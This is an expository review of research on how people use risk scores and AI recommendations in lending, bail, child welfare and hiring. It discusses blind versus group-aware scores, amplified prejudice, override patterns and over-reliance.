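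Another method is to correct the belief and see whether behaviour changes. Bohren and colleagues asked 589 online workers in the United States and India to answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people then acted as employers, each viewing the profiles of 20 workers and offering each worker a wage. The profiles gave gender, nationality and age but no test result. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for each of that worker's correct answers. The employers then estimated each group's average score, learned the true averages, and made offers to ten more workers.

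| | Men's lead over women | Indians' lead over Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.32 | −0.65 |
| Correct answers, as employers believed | 1.89 | 2.72 |
| First wage offers (cents) | 1.05 | 2.14 |
| Wage offers after learning the true averages (cents) | 1.69 | 1.07 |

Employers offered Indian workers higher wages than Americans, although the Indian workers did slightly worse on the test. Employers' mistaken beliefs can explain the whole gap in offers, which halved when employers learned the truth. Without knowing about those beliefs, an observer would suspect that employers disliked Americans.

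The same information widened the gap between men and women, because employers had underestimated the difference between the two groups' results. That change was marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but clearer when Bohren and colleagues compared each employer's offers before and after the information. Correcting a belief makes decisions more equal only if the person had overestimated the difference.

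### Leaving the group out of the score

Designers often try to prevent discrimination by withholding group membership from the model. The Public Safety Assessment leaves out race and gender, and a large European experiment on hiring and lending used a fair model that left out gender and nationality. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why this may fail when a person makes the decision.

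The model compares two kinds of score. A *blind* score is the average outcome for everyone with the same recorded information as the applicant, whatever their group. A *group-aware* score averages only those who are also in the applicant's group. In both cases, the decision-maker sees which group the applicant belongs to. The decision-maker starts with beliefs about the groups, updates those beliefs after seeing the score, and decides based on them.

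A blind score carries information about the groups taken together, but none about the difference between them. Let q be group B's share of the people with a given record. Then

blind score = (1 − q) × group A's risk + q × group B's risk.

If the groups are equally large, a score of 30% is as consistent with a risk of 25% in A and 35% in B as with a risk of 30% in both. The score therefore gives someone who already believes in a ten-point gap no reason to drop that belief. A group-aware score removes the ambiguity by giving group B's risk directly.

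In the simplest case, the decision-maker keeps their belief about the gap after seeing a blind score but fully accepts a group-aware score. The estimated risks of two people with the same record then differ as follows.

| Who decides | With a blind score | With a group-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | No gap | The true gap |
| A person who sees the score | The gap the person believes in | The true gap |

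The first row supports the usual argument for blind scores, because removing group membership removes the gap. The second row applies to most courts and many banks. There, a blind score produces a smaller gap than a group-aware one only if the decision-maker underestimates the real difference between groups, and it produces a larger gap if they overestimate that difference.

A blind score can even strengthen a false belief. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the true risk is 35% in both. A loan officer is almost certain that group A's risk is 30% and less sure that group B's is 34%, so the officer expects a blind score of 32%. When the score is 35%, the officer attributes nearly all of the difference to group B and raises the estimate of its risk to about 40%. The believed gap grows from 4 points to almost 10, although the score was correct and the officer updated sensibly from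 a mistaken starting point.

### A loan refused on a fair score

Suppose the true risk of default is 30% in both groups and a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 35%. An applicant from group B has a blind score of 30%. The loan officer wrongly believes that people in group B are ten percentage points more likely to default and that the score doesn't reflect this, so the officer raises it to 40% and refuses the loan.

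Now suppose the bank uses a group-aware score and tells the officer so. The score is still 30%, because the groups carry the same risk. Since the score would already reflect the group difference the officer had in mind, the officer has no reason to raise it, and the applicant gets the loan.

The officer has to know that the score already accounts for group membership. Otherwise the officer will add the ten points and count group membership twice.

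The refusal also depends on how the officer reasons. The officer reaches 40% by treating the blind score as group A's risk and adding the whole gap to it. But the blind score is an average across both groups. If the groups are equally large, a more consistent officer would put group A at 25% and group B at 35%, which is exactly at the cut-off. This reasoning gives group B nearly 40% only when group B is a small minority, because the average then almost entirely reflects group A.

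Gillis and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, in which predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender disparity in people's decisions, as their theory predicts for people who overestimate a difference. A laboratory result can show that blind scores sometimes backfire, but not how often they do so in courts or banks.

### When the cause is dislike

A group-aware score helps by changing what the officer believes about risk. An officer who dislikes group B may already accept that its members carry a 30% risk, but refuse any of them whose risk is above 25% while lending to members of group A with risks up to 35%. This officer has no reason to decide differently after learning that the score accounts for group.

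| Loan officer | Blind score of 30% | Score of 30%, known to account for group |
|---|---|---|
| No prejudice | Lends | Lends |
| Wrongly believes group B is ten points riskier | Refuses | Lends |
| Dislikes group B and refuses its members above 25% | Refuses | Refuses |

The remedy also fails if no evidence can shift the false belief. Bohren and colleagues point out that such a belief may itself come from dislike. The original model of Gillis and colleagues does not cover biased preferences or beliefs of this kind. The Max Planck Institute's talk abstract *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2025) describes a later version that includes preferences, in which leaving out group information can still increase disparities in some contexts.

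Hiding the applicant's group from the person deciding, instead of from the model, could counter both dislike and false belief. A California law passed in 2022 takes this approach with prosecutors, requiring them to make an initial decision on whether to charge someone after reading a police report without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested a program they had built to remove these details. Prosecutors used the program in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

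In a sample of real police reports, 98.2% of the narratives contained at least one detail that the law covers before the program edited them, and only 3.3% did afterwards. But the remaining text can reveal race, for example by naming a neighbourhood. The program therefore also removes locations and further physical descriptions, such as hairstyles. These extra edits eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal about race that remained after the legally required edits, leaving more than half of it.

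Walia and colleagues measured how well the program hides race but did not test whether it changes who faces charges. They also describe the evidence of racial bias in charging as mixed, so there may be less prejudice to remove than the law's supporters expect. The method suits only decisions that people make on paper. A bail judge, for example, sees the defendant in the courtroom or on a video link.

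### The legal objection to group-aware scores

A score that uses group membership may be illegal even if its purpose is to prevent discrimination. Under US lending rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), a creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating" creditworthiness, and the prohibited bases include race and sex. If groups A and B in the loan example were racial groups, an American bank could not use the group-aware score, even though it would give both groups the same number.

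Such rules rest on the principle that people should be judged as individuals. Under US employment law, an employer cannot reject a tall woman for a job that requires height on the grounds that women are shorter on average. The generalisation is true, but it does not apply to her. The objection to using group membership in a score is strongest when the groups' risks really differ. If people with a certain record have a 25% risk of default in group A and 35% in group B, a group-aware score rates everyone in group B with that record ten percentage points riskier, including those who would repay. The score replaces the officer's false belief with a true average, which may still be unfair to the applicant.

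The same US lending rules treat age differently. They generally forbid creditors to consider an applicant's age, but allow it as a predictive variable in a statistically sound scoring system, subject to conditions. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says in its official commentary that a lender may combine such a score with its own judgement of other factors, such as cash flow. For age, the law therefore allows something close to the theory's recommendation that the model account for a characteristic so that the officer does not have to.

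A lender might be able to correct officers' false beliefs about race and sex without adding either to the score. It could tell officers that, among past borrowers with a blind score of 30%, both groups defaulted equally often. This resembles the information Bohren and colleagues gave employers, and it has the same weakness. If the true difference between the groups is larger than officers think, learning this will make them harsher. Selective labels could also make the comparison misleading if officers had accepted only the safest members of group B.

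### Why a more precise score can increase discrimination

Improving a score can also make a prejudiced officer's decisions more unequal, even if the score has no bias of its own. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, a working paper from Queen's University in Canada, explains how. The model's prediction equals the applicant's true risk plus random error. The officer adds a fixed penalty for members of group B and refuses anyone whose total exceeds the cut-off:

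total = true risk + random error + penalty (group B only).

With a cut-off of 35% and a penalty of ten points, group B in effect faces a cut-off of 25%. Prejudice most directly harms members of group B whose true risk is between 25% and 35%. If the predictions were perfect, all of them would be refused a loan that they would have got as members of group A.

Some of these applicants still get loans because random error leads the model to underestimate their risk. Khan describes them as "saved by randomness". If an applicant's true risk is 30% but the model puts it at 22%, the officer adds ten points, gets 32% and approves the loan. A more precise model makes fewer such errors, so fewer applicants get loans this way.

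The table shows the chance of getting a loan when the typical error (the standard deviation of a normal distribution) falls from 10 points to 5.

| True risk | Error of 10 points: group A | Error of 10 points: group B | Gap (points) | Error of 5 points: group A | Error of 5 points: group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 69% | 24 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 |
| 30% | 69% | 31% | 38 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
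| 40% | 31% | 7% | 24 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 |

For applicants with a true risk of 30%, the gap grows from 38 points to 68. Half of the increase comes from group B applicants who no longer benefit from a lucky error, and half from group A applicants who no longer suffer from an unlucky one. The gap shrinks for safer and riskier applicants, because a precise score more often puts them on the same side of both cut-offs.

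Whether discrimination rises overall therefore depends on how many people are in the middle. If all applicants had one of these three risks, the average gap would rise only if more than about 22% of them were at 30%. Khan finds the same in simulations. When true risks followed a bell curve centred on 50%, greater precision increased total discrimination with a cut-off of 50%, near which many applicants fell, but could reduce it with a cut-off of 25%. The changes were larger when the penalty was heavy and the old model was noisy.

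Khan assumes that both groups have the same spread of true risks, that the model's errors are normally distributed and average out to zero, and that the officer's penalty stays the same when the model improves. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the hiring model of Bohren and colleagues, an employer who gets better evidence about individuals relies less on beliefs about their group. If officers did the same, the penalty would shrink as the model improved. Khan replies that officers may not know the model has improved, cannot see how it works, and get little feedback on their decisions. That is plausible for the first months after an upgrade, but less so over many years.

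The assumption is easier to accept if the penalty comes from dislike. An officer who does not want to lend to group B can trust the new score completely and still hold applicants from that group to a stricter cut-off. Khan treats false belief and dislike as interchangeable causes of the penalty, but a false belief is more likely to fade as the score improves.

Nobody has shown from real decisions how common this effect is, and Khan's paper contains no data on actual lenders. It does identify the risk that evaluators will blame a better model if the gap in loan approvals widens after a bank adopts it. *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), the John Deutsch Institute's summary of Khan's later policy paper, points out that the cause could also be overrides or a shifted threshold. In the loan example, retraining the model would not help, because its scores were already fair to both groups.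 The bank would have to change how its officers use the scores.

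## Evidence on prejudice in courts, child welfare, hiring and lending

If prejudice affects how people use a model, we would expect them to respond differently to the same score or recommendation depending on the group of the person being assessed. Researchers have found such differences in bail decisions and in some experiments. But in child welfare and recruitment, people have sometimes produced smaller gaps between groups than the model would have produced alone.

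### A recommendation to release in Kentucky

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists the 12 questions that Kentucky used to score defendants from March 2011. For example, a pending case added seven points and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer phoned the judge and gave the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within minutes.

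In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that, to match judges' existing practice, the law would have had to recommend such release only for scores below 4, rather than below 14.

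Judges often overrode the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

Albright first examined race in a 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Among defendants at moderate risk, judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white ones, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. The article quotes one explanation, that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for a white defendant and high risk for a Black one.

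Comparing defendants by label alone doesn't rule out another explanation. "Moderate" covers scores from 6 to 13, so Black defendants in that band may have had higher scores on average, and judges may have reacted to their longer records. In a March 2024 draft of a later paper, Albright compares defendants with identical scores and finds that Black defendants still benefited less from the lenient recommendation.

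Most of that gap came from differences between judges. Judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. A gap can arise this way even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose one judge raises the share of lenient decisions from 30% to 50% for everyone, and another stays at 30%. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants come before the judge who changed, the share of lenient decisions rises from 30% to 46% for white defendants and from 30% to 34% for Black defendants.

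| | Before the recommendation | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants given lenient bail | 30% | 46% |
| Black defendants given lenient bail | 30% | 34% |

The state is still treating defendants unequally, because their chance of release depends on where police arrest them. Training each judge to treat defendants alike would not remove this disparity. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, attributes such disparities to the risk tools and suggests educating judges and perhaps rebuilding the algorithm. But a new algorithm would not help much either if the disparity comes from how different courts respond to the same advice.

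The abstract and introduction of the April 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer mention race, so the result on race is less settled than the rest of the paper.

### Cover for a lenient decision

The 2025 version examines why the recommendation changed decisions. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. If the recommendation only conveyed information about risk, it should have had little effect on those cases. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of the rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright attributes an increase of 30% to 40% in marginal cases to the recommendation itself.

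As a check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low risk, but lenient bail still became about 15 percentage points more common for them.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, because a judge could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Suppose a judge considers a failed release three times as bad as needless harshness, and so chooses the harsher option when the risk exceeds 25%. If the recommendation makes a failed release half as bad for the judge, the threshold rises to 40%. Defendants with a risk between 25% and 40% now get lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

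Albright suggests one explanation for the racial gap, which is that judges may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from political backlash in more racially mixed places. An unprejudiced judge who feared a worse reaction in those places could then still pass on the prejudice of voters or newspapers. The court data are consistent with this explanation but do not measure what judges feared.

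### Unequal use of the same score in the laboratory

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared assessments of the same defendants made with and without a risk score, a comparison that court records of judges' decisions cannot provide. Each of the 554 online participants read profiles of 25 real defendants, drawn from a set of 500, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's risk score. The model used age, type of offence and criminal record but not race, which the profiles included.

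Green and Chen measured the score's influence for each defendant as a weight of advice. They used the average estimate made without the score as the first estimate and the average made with it as the final one.

When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, so participants were more willing to raise their estimates toward the score when the defendant was Black.

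Scores above the unaided estimate raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that could be due to chance. The difference was statistically clearer when Green and Chen counted every prediction separately, but predictions about the same defendant are not fully independent evidence.

Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Departures from the score had no significant link with race once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendant. Participants were reacting to previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The model had already used these facts, so participants were counting them twice. People can make this error without being prejudiced, but it affected Black defendants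 more.

The score still made participants more accurate for both races, with a similar share of the possible improvement for each, but a large gap in false positive rates remained. Participants who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. A false positive is a prediction above 50% for someone who went on to behave well.

### A fair model and a discriminatory one

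*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, tested what professionals do when the model itself discriminates. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". To measure how well the applicants would do in a job, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In an imitation of a loan, each applicant received money worth about €4.30, which then tripled, and chose how much to give back to the lender.

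The researchers trained two models on the results for each task. The fair model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without a model (460 people), with the fair model (474) or with the discriminatory model (477). Before choosing, they all stated how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers warned those who used the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. All participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well or repaid more.

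Professionals who worked without a model favoured women. Those with the fair model showed no gender bias, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, however. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italians, and professionals without a model favoured Germans overall. The discriminatory model pushed choices against Italians.

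Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. The discriminatory model could reverse the gender bias despite its weak influence because the professionals' own preference for women was not strong.

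People who said they preferred men still chose men more often, and this link was about equally strong with the fair model, the discriminatory model and no model. Khan had raised the possibility that a good model might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, but Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this. Their experiment tests the idea only indirectly, because it varied the facts that the model used and did not set out to make the same model more precise.

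The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, although the professionals' choices hurt women less than always following the discriminatory model, which strongly favoured men, would have. The professionals paid little attention to models in general, which weakened the effects of both the discriminatory model and the fair one.

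In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. This attitude, along with pay that depended only on performance, may help explain why a warning about discrimination had so little effect in the experiment. Adding gender and nationality raised the models' measured accuracy from about 85% to 91% or 92%, so a decision-maker who cared only about results had a reason to accept the discriminatory advice.

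The lending half of the experiment is weak evidence about how banks lend. Every borrower had the money to repay, so the task measured whether lenders expected borrowers to be honest. A loan officer has to judge whether someone will be able to repay, and can usually check their credit history.

### Following a racially biased recommender

In the European experiment, applicants often differed in education, income and interview score, so professionals had reasons to disagree with the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues removed those reasons in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They gave 528 online participants in the United States a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified and had work histories of similar quality. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate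 was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose him.

All the candidates were men. Their names and membership in student and community groups indicated their race. The jobs were either high-status, such as computer systems analyst, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose both candidates from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often they chose both white candidates.

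| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Both white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the advice favoured one group, they mostly favoured that group too, whichever it was. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, based on how three real language models ranked CVs. For high-status jobs, this AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time, so they did not noticeably correct the bias.

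The AI's recommendations affected even participants who rated them as low quality. When choosing for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates if the AI recommended only non-white candidates than if they had no advice.

The 90% figure probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a biased model in ordinary hiring. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie, and they received the same payment whatever they chose. Each participant also saw only one set of completely one-sided recommendations. Two white names on a list of two could easily be a coincidence, and a recruiter would need to see many lists to know that the system was biased.

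Participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily people link a racial group with high or low status, and answered questions about how competent they thought each group was. On average, both measures favoured white people, although the questions showed only a small difference between white and Asian people. Neither measure helped predict whom participants chose. Taking the association test before choosing seemed to make people about 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

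### Advice that fits a stereotype

A person might also follow a biased model selectively, accepting its advice when it fits a stereotype and questioning it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss this possibility, which they call "selective adherence", in a 2023 article on public-sector decisions. Suppose an algorithm flags two benefit claims as possible fraud, and one of the claimants is an immigrant. An official who investigates the immigrant at once, but checks the other claimant's file first, is adhering selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the article among research in which people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe.

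To show selective adherence, researchers must find that advice changes decisions more when it matches the stereotype, which requires knowing what people would have decided without the advice. Agreement alone is not enough, because an official who distrusts immigrants will make decisions that match more of the flags against them even without looking at the algorithm's output.

In the European study by Gaudeul and colleagues, personal preferences had about the same influence with or without a model. They write that people followed the discriminatory model more often when its preferences matched their own. This does not mean that the model influenced those people more than it influenced anyone else, since people who prefer men will often agree with a model that prefers men.

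Green and Chen had the necessary comparison group and found that higher scores had more influence for Black defendants. This is evidence of selective adherence, though the effect was small. The Washington hiring experiment also had the comparison group but shows little sign of selective adherence. For high-status jobs, advice favouring white candidates moved choices by 41 percentage points and advice favouring non-white candidates moved them by 40. For low-status jobs, advice moved choices by 28 points when it matched the stereotype and by 43 when it went against it.

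The task may explain the difference. Green and Chen's participants estimated a risk, and a criminal record gave them a respectable reason to raise their estimate. Participants choosing between equally qualified candidates had no such reason, and some may have welcomed advice that kept them from looking prejudiced. Neither group had a public official's experience or workload.

### The racial gap at Allegheny's hotline

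The strongest claim that people can reduce a model's disparities comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. In 2022, Cheng and co-authors reported that the shares of Black and white children screened in for investigation would have differed by 20 percentage points under the tool alone, but differed by 9 points when workers made the decisions using the tool.

The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team repeated its analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) give the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The figures cover reports that workers were free to accept or reject.

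| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, accepting all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, accepting only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main result held, since the workers' gap was still much smaller than the tool's. Stapleton and colleagues used the rule in the third row for the comparison. Under that rule, more children would be investigated than under the workers' decisions, which can affect the size of the gap. But the tool's gap is also larger than the workers' under the much stricter rule in the last row, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain the result.

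The first two rows show that the gap in workers' decisions was almost the same before and after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues also saw only a slight fall in the rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children. Workers "reduced" the disparity by preventing the tool from widening it, mainly because they continued to decide much as they had before. The figures do not show that they noticed a racial bias in the scores and corrected it.

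A smaller gap would not be worth having if it meant missing children in danger, and the evidence on this is unclear. In the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that either can be called more accurate. The measure is doubtful in any case, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal from home, one of the outcomes the tool predicts. Workers were also not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

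The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills avoids some of these problems. Giving workers access to a risk score did not widen disparities in children's health or in how closely the agency watched families, and there were signs that it narrowed them. Workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions, so the result is not explained simply by workers ignoring it. These findings and the fall in hospital admissions are better evidence than Allegheny's that workers using a score can help children without increasing inequality.

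### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also produced more balanced results than their AI system. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023 they have first seen an AI model's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025.

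They measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance of being contacted was 80% of a man's.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
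| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |

Recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations had the most balanced lists. The people they contacted from the recommendations had a ratio of 0.791, better than that of the recommendations as a whole. When they then searched for more candidates by hand, the ratio was 0.876, higher than when recruiters searched without having looked at the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI do better together than either does alone.

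The advantage over recruiters working alone is less certain than that suggests. Recruiters chose whether to consult the AI for each job, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, and gender ratios vary widely by type of job. Among the people recruiters contacted, the average ratio was 0.37 in telecommunications and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. A different mix of jobs could therefore create a difference between the last two rows of the table.

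The AI's own lists suggest that it did. For jobs where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.699 across all jobs. That implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters skipped them. This difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter made a choice, and it is most of the 0.041 advantage that recruiters with the AI had over those without it. Kaya and Bogers give the advantage as 0.063 in their text, but that figure matches the later manual searches, not the complete lists in their table.

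The comparison between recruiters and the AI alone is more reliable, because the recruiters improved on the lists they were given. But they worked under unusual conditions, as Jobindex has hidden candidates' names and photos since September 2021 and also masks gender and date of birth. A recruiter could still guess gender from a career history, but had much less opportunity to act on a preference for men or women than the professionals in the European experiment, who saw each applicant's gender on the screen. The results are therefore weak evidence of what recruiters would do if they were shown applicants' gender.

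### When discretion helps

Discretion is more likely to help when people know something the model does not. Hotline workers hear what the caller is worried about today, while Allegheny's tool relies on county records. In the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the discriminatory model the same six facts that the professionals saw, so nobody had extra information about an applicant that could justify an override. Overrides could reflect only noise, personal preference or a wish to be fair, and the professionals' choices showed little sign of a wish to be fair.

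People may also decide more fairly when they take more time. At Jobindex, the ratio among recruiters who skipped the AI rose from 0.687 for the candidates they viewed to 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny of each candidate led to fairer choices. If so, courts that decide bail in a few minutes by telephone would be a poor setting for overrides.

Another explanation does not assume that people try to be fair. Suppose a search engine or an AI ranks women too low, so that a woman must be better qualified than a man to appear near the top. The women recruiters see will then be better qualified than the men on average. A recruiter who cannot see gender and chooses the best candidates will pick more of the women and partly undo the bias. On this account, people correct a model well when they judge the merits of the case themselves and cannot see which group the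 person belongs to. The Washington participants could not have done this, since their candidates were equally qualified and had visible racial identities.

Incentives can push decision-makers toward leniency or harshness. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation protected them from blame, and they may have remained harsh where they expected less protection. The professionals in the European experiment put their company's interests first. An employer that rewards only performance, or a public that punishes only failed releases, can therefore lead people without strong prejudice to make unequal decisions.

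### Whether a gap proves prejudice

Unequal treatment of people with the same score is a reason to investigate but does not prove prejudice. In Kentucky, much of the racial gap came from differences between courts. In Green and Chen's experiment, part of the gap came from double counting. Virginia's judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with equally high scores, but they may have known things about the cases that the score left out.

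Economists use an *outcome test* to help detect prejudice. A judge who applies the same standard to everyone should release people up to the same level of risk in each group, so the riskiest white defendants released should be as risky as the riskiest Black defendants released. If the white defendants in this comparison are riskier, the judge has been stricter with Black defendants.

To test for this, researchers compare strict and lenient judges who see similar cases, and look at the extra people the lenient judges release. Averages cannot show it because they mix borderline cases with easy ones. Suppose each judge hears 100 cases from each group.

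| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Extra people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 70 released, 10 fail | 80 released, 14 fail | 4 of 10 fail |
| Black defendants | 70 released, 12 fail | 80 released, 14 fail | 2 of 10 fail |

The lenient judge released 80 defendants from each group, and 14 in each group failed. But the borderline white defendants were twice as likely to fail as the borderline Black ones, so a fair standard would have released more Black defendants or fewer white ones.

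Arnold, Dobbie and Yang applied this logic to bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia. In a working-paper version of *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, they estimate that, among defendants at the margin of release, white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be arrested again than Black defendants. The bias was greater among defendants whose records suggested high risk. Accurate beliefs about average differences between groups cannot explain this gap on their own, because a judge who estimated everyone's risk correctly and applied one cut-off would leave no gap at the margin.

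The test does not distinguish dislike from false belief, because both leave the same pattern in the records. It also depends on lenient and strict judges ranking defendants in broadly similar ways, so that the extra people lenient judges release are the borderline cases.

Equal outcomes do not prove that people are unprejudiced either. The Washington participants associated white people with higher status, yet without AI advice they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. They may have kept their attitudes out of a decision that was clearly about qualifications. The same people might behave differently when a weaker record or an ambiguous score gives them a reason to hesitate.

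## Dividing cases and presenting advice

An organisation whose staff often override good advice may want them to follow the model more closely, but most measures that make people follow good advice also make them follow bad advice. In the investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues, for example, the chatbot swayed people towards whichever fund it promoted, good or bad.

Suppose a person and a model disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases. The table shows how many of these the person gets right when the model is right in 60 and when it is right in 40.

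| How often the person follows the model | Model right in 60 | Model right in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, whatever the advice | 50 | 50 |
| 80% of the time, whatever the advice | 56 | 44 |
| 90% of the time when it is right, 60% when it is wrong | 70 | 60 |

Going from 50% to 80% helps with the first model and does harm with the second. Even with the first, the person would do better by following every recommendation, which gets 60 right. The person does better than that only in the third row, because there they accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

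An organisation can avoid depending on that skill by deciding in advance which cases go to the model and which to a person. Or it can try to improve the skill by changing how it presents the advice.

### Less effort with a better model

People may over-rely on a model because checking its advice takes effort, and the effort looks less worthwhile when the model is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes this with a mathematical model of a recruiter, who can either accept the AI's verdict on a candidate without effort or make an effort to find out the truth. If being right is worth 1, checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the verdict is wrong exceeds the effort of checking, measured on the same scale.

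Suppose checking a candidate takes enough effort that it is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 20%. If the AI's signal implies a 70% chance that a candidate is good, the recruiter checks and makes no mistake. A more accurate AI might put the same candidate at 85%. The recruiter then stops checking and misjudges 15% of such candidates. The more accurate AI has led to worse decisions, although the recruiter has sensibly saved effort. The example assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which it rarely does in hiring.

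Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to pick candidates with strong maths skills, and Dell'Acqua checked their choices against test results from an international survey of adults. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect.

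| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% model spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% model. But they were about as quick as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker model may have made people more careful, rather than the better one making them careless. A second measure of effort was how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, and it did not differ significantly between the two groups with a model.

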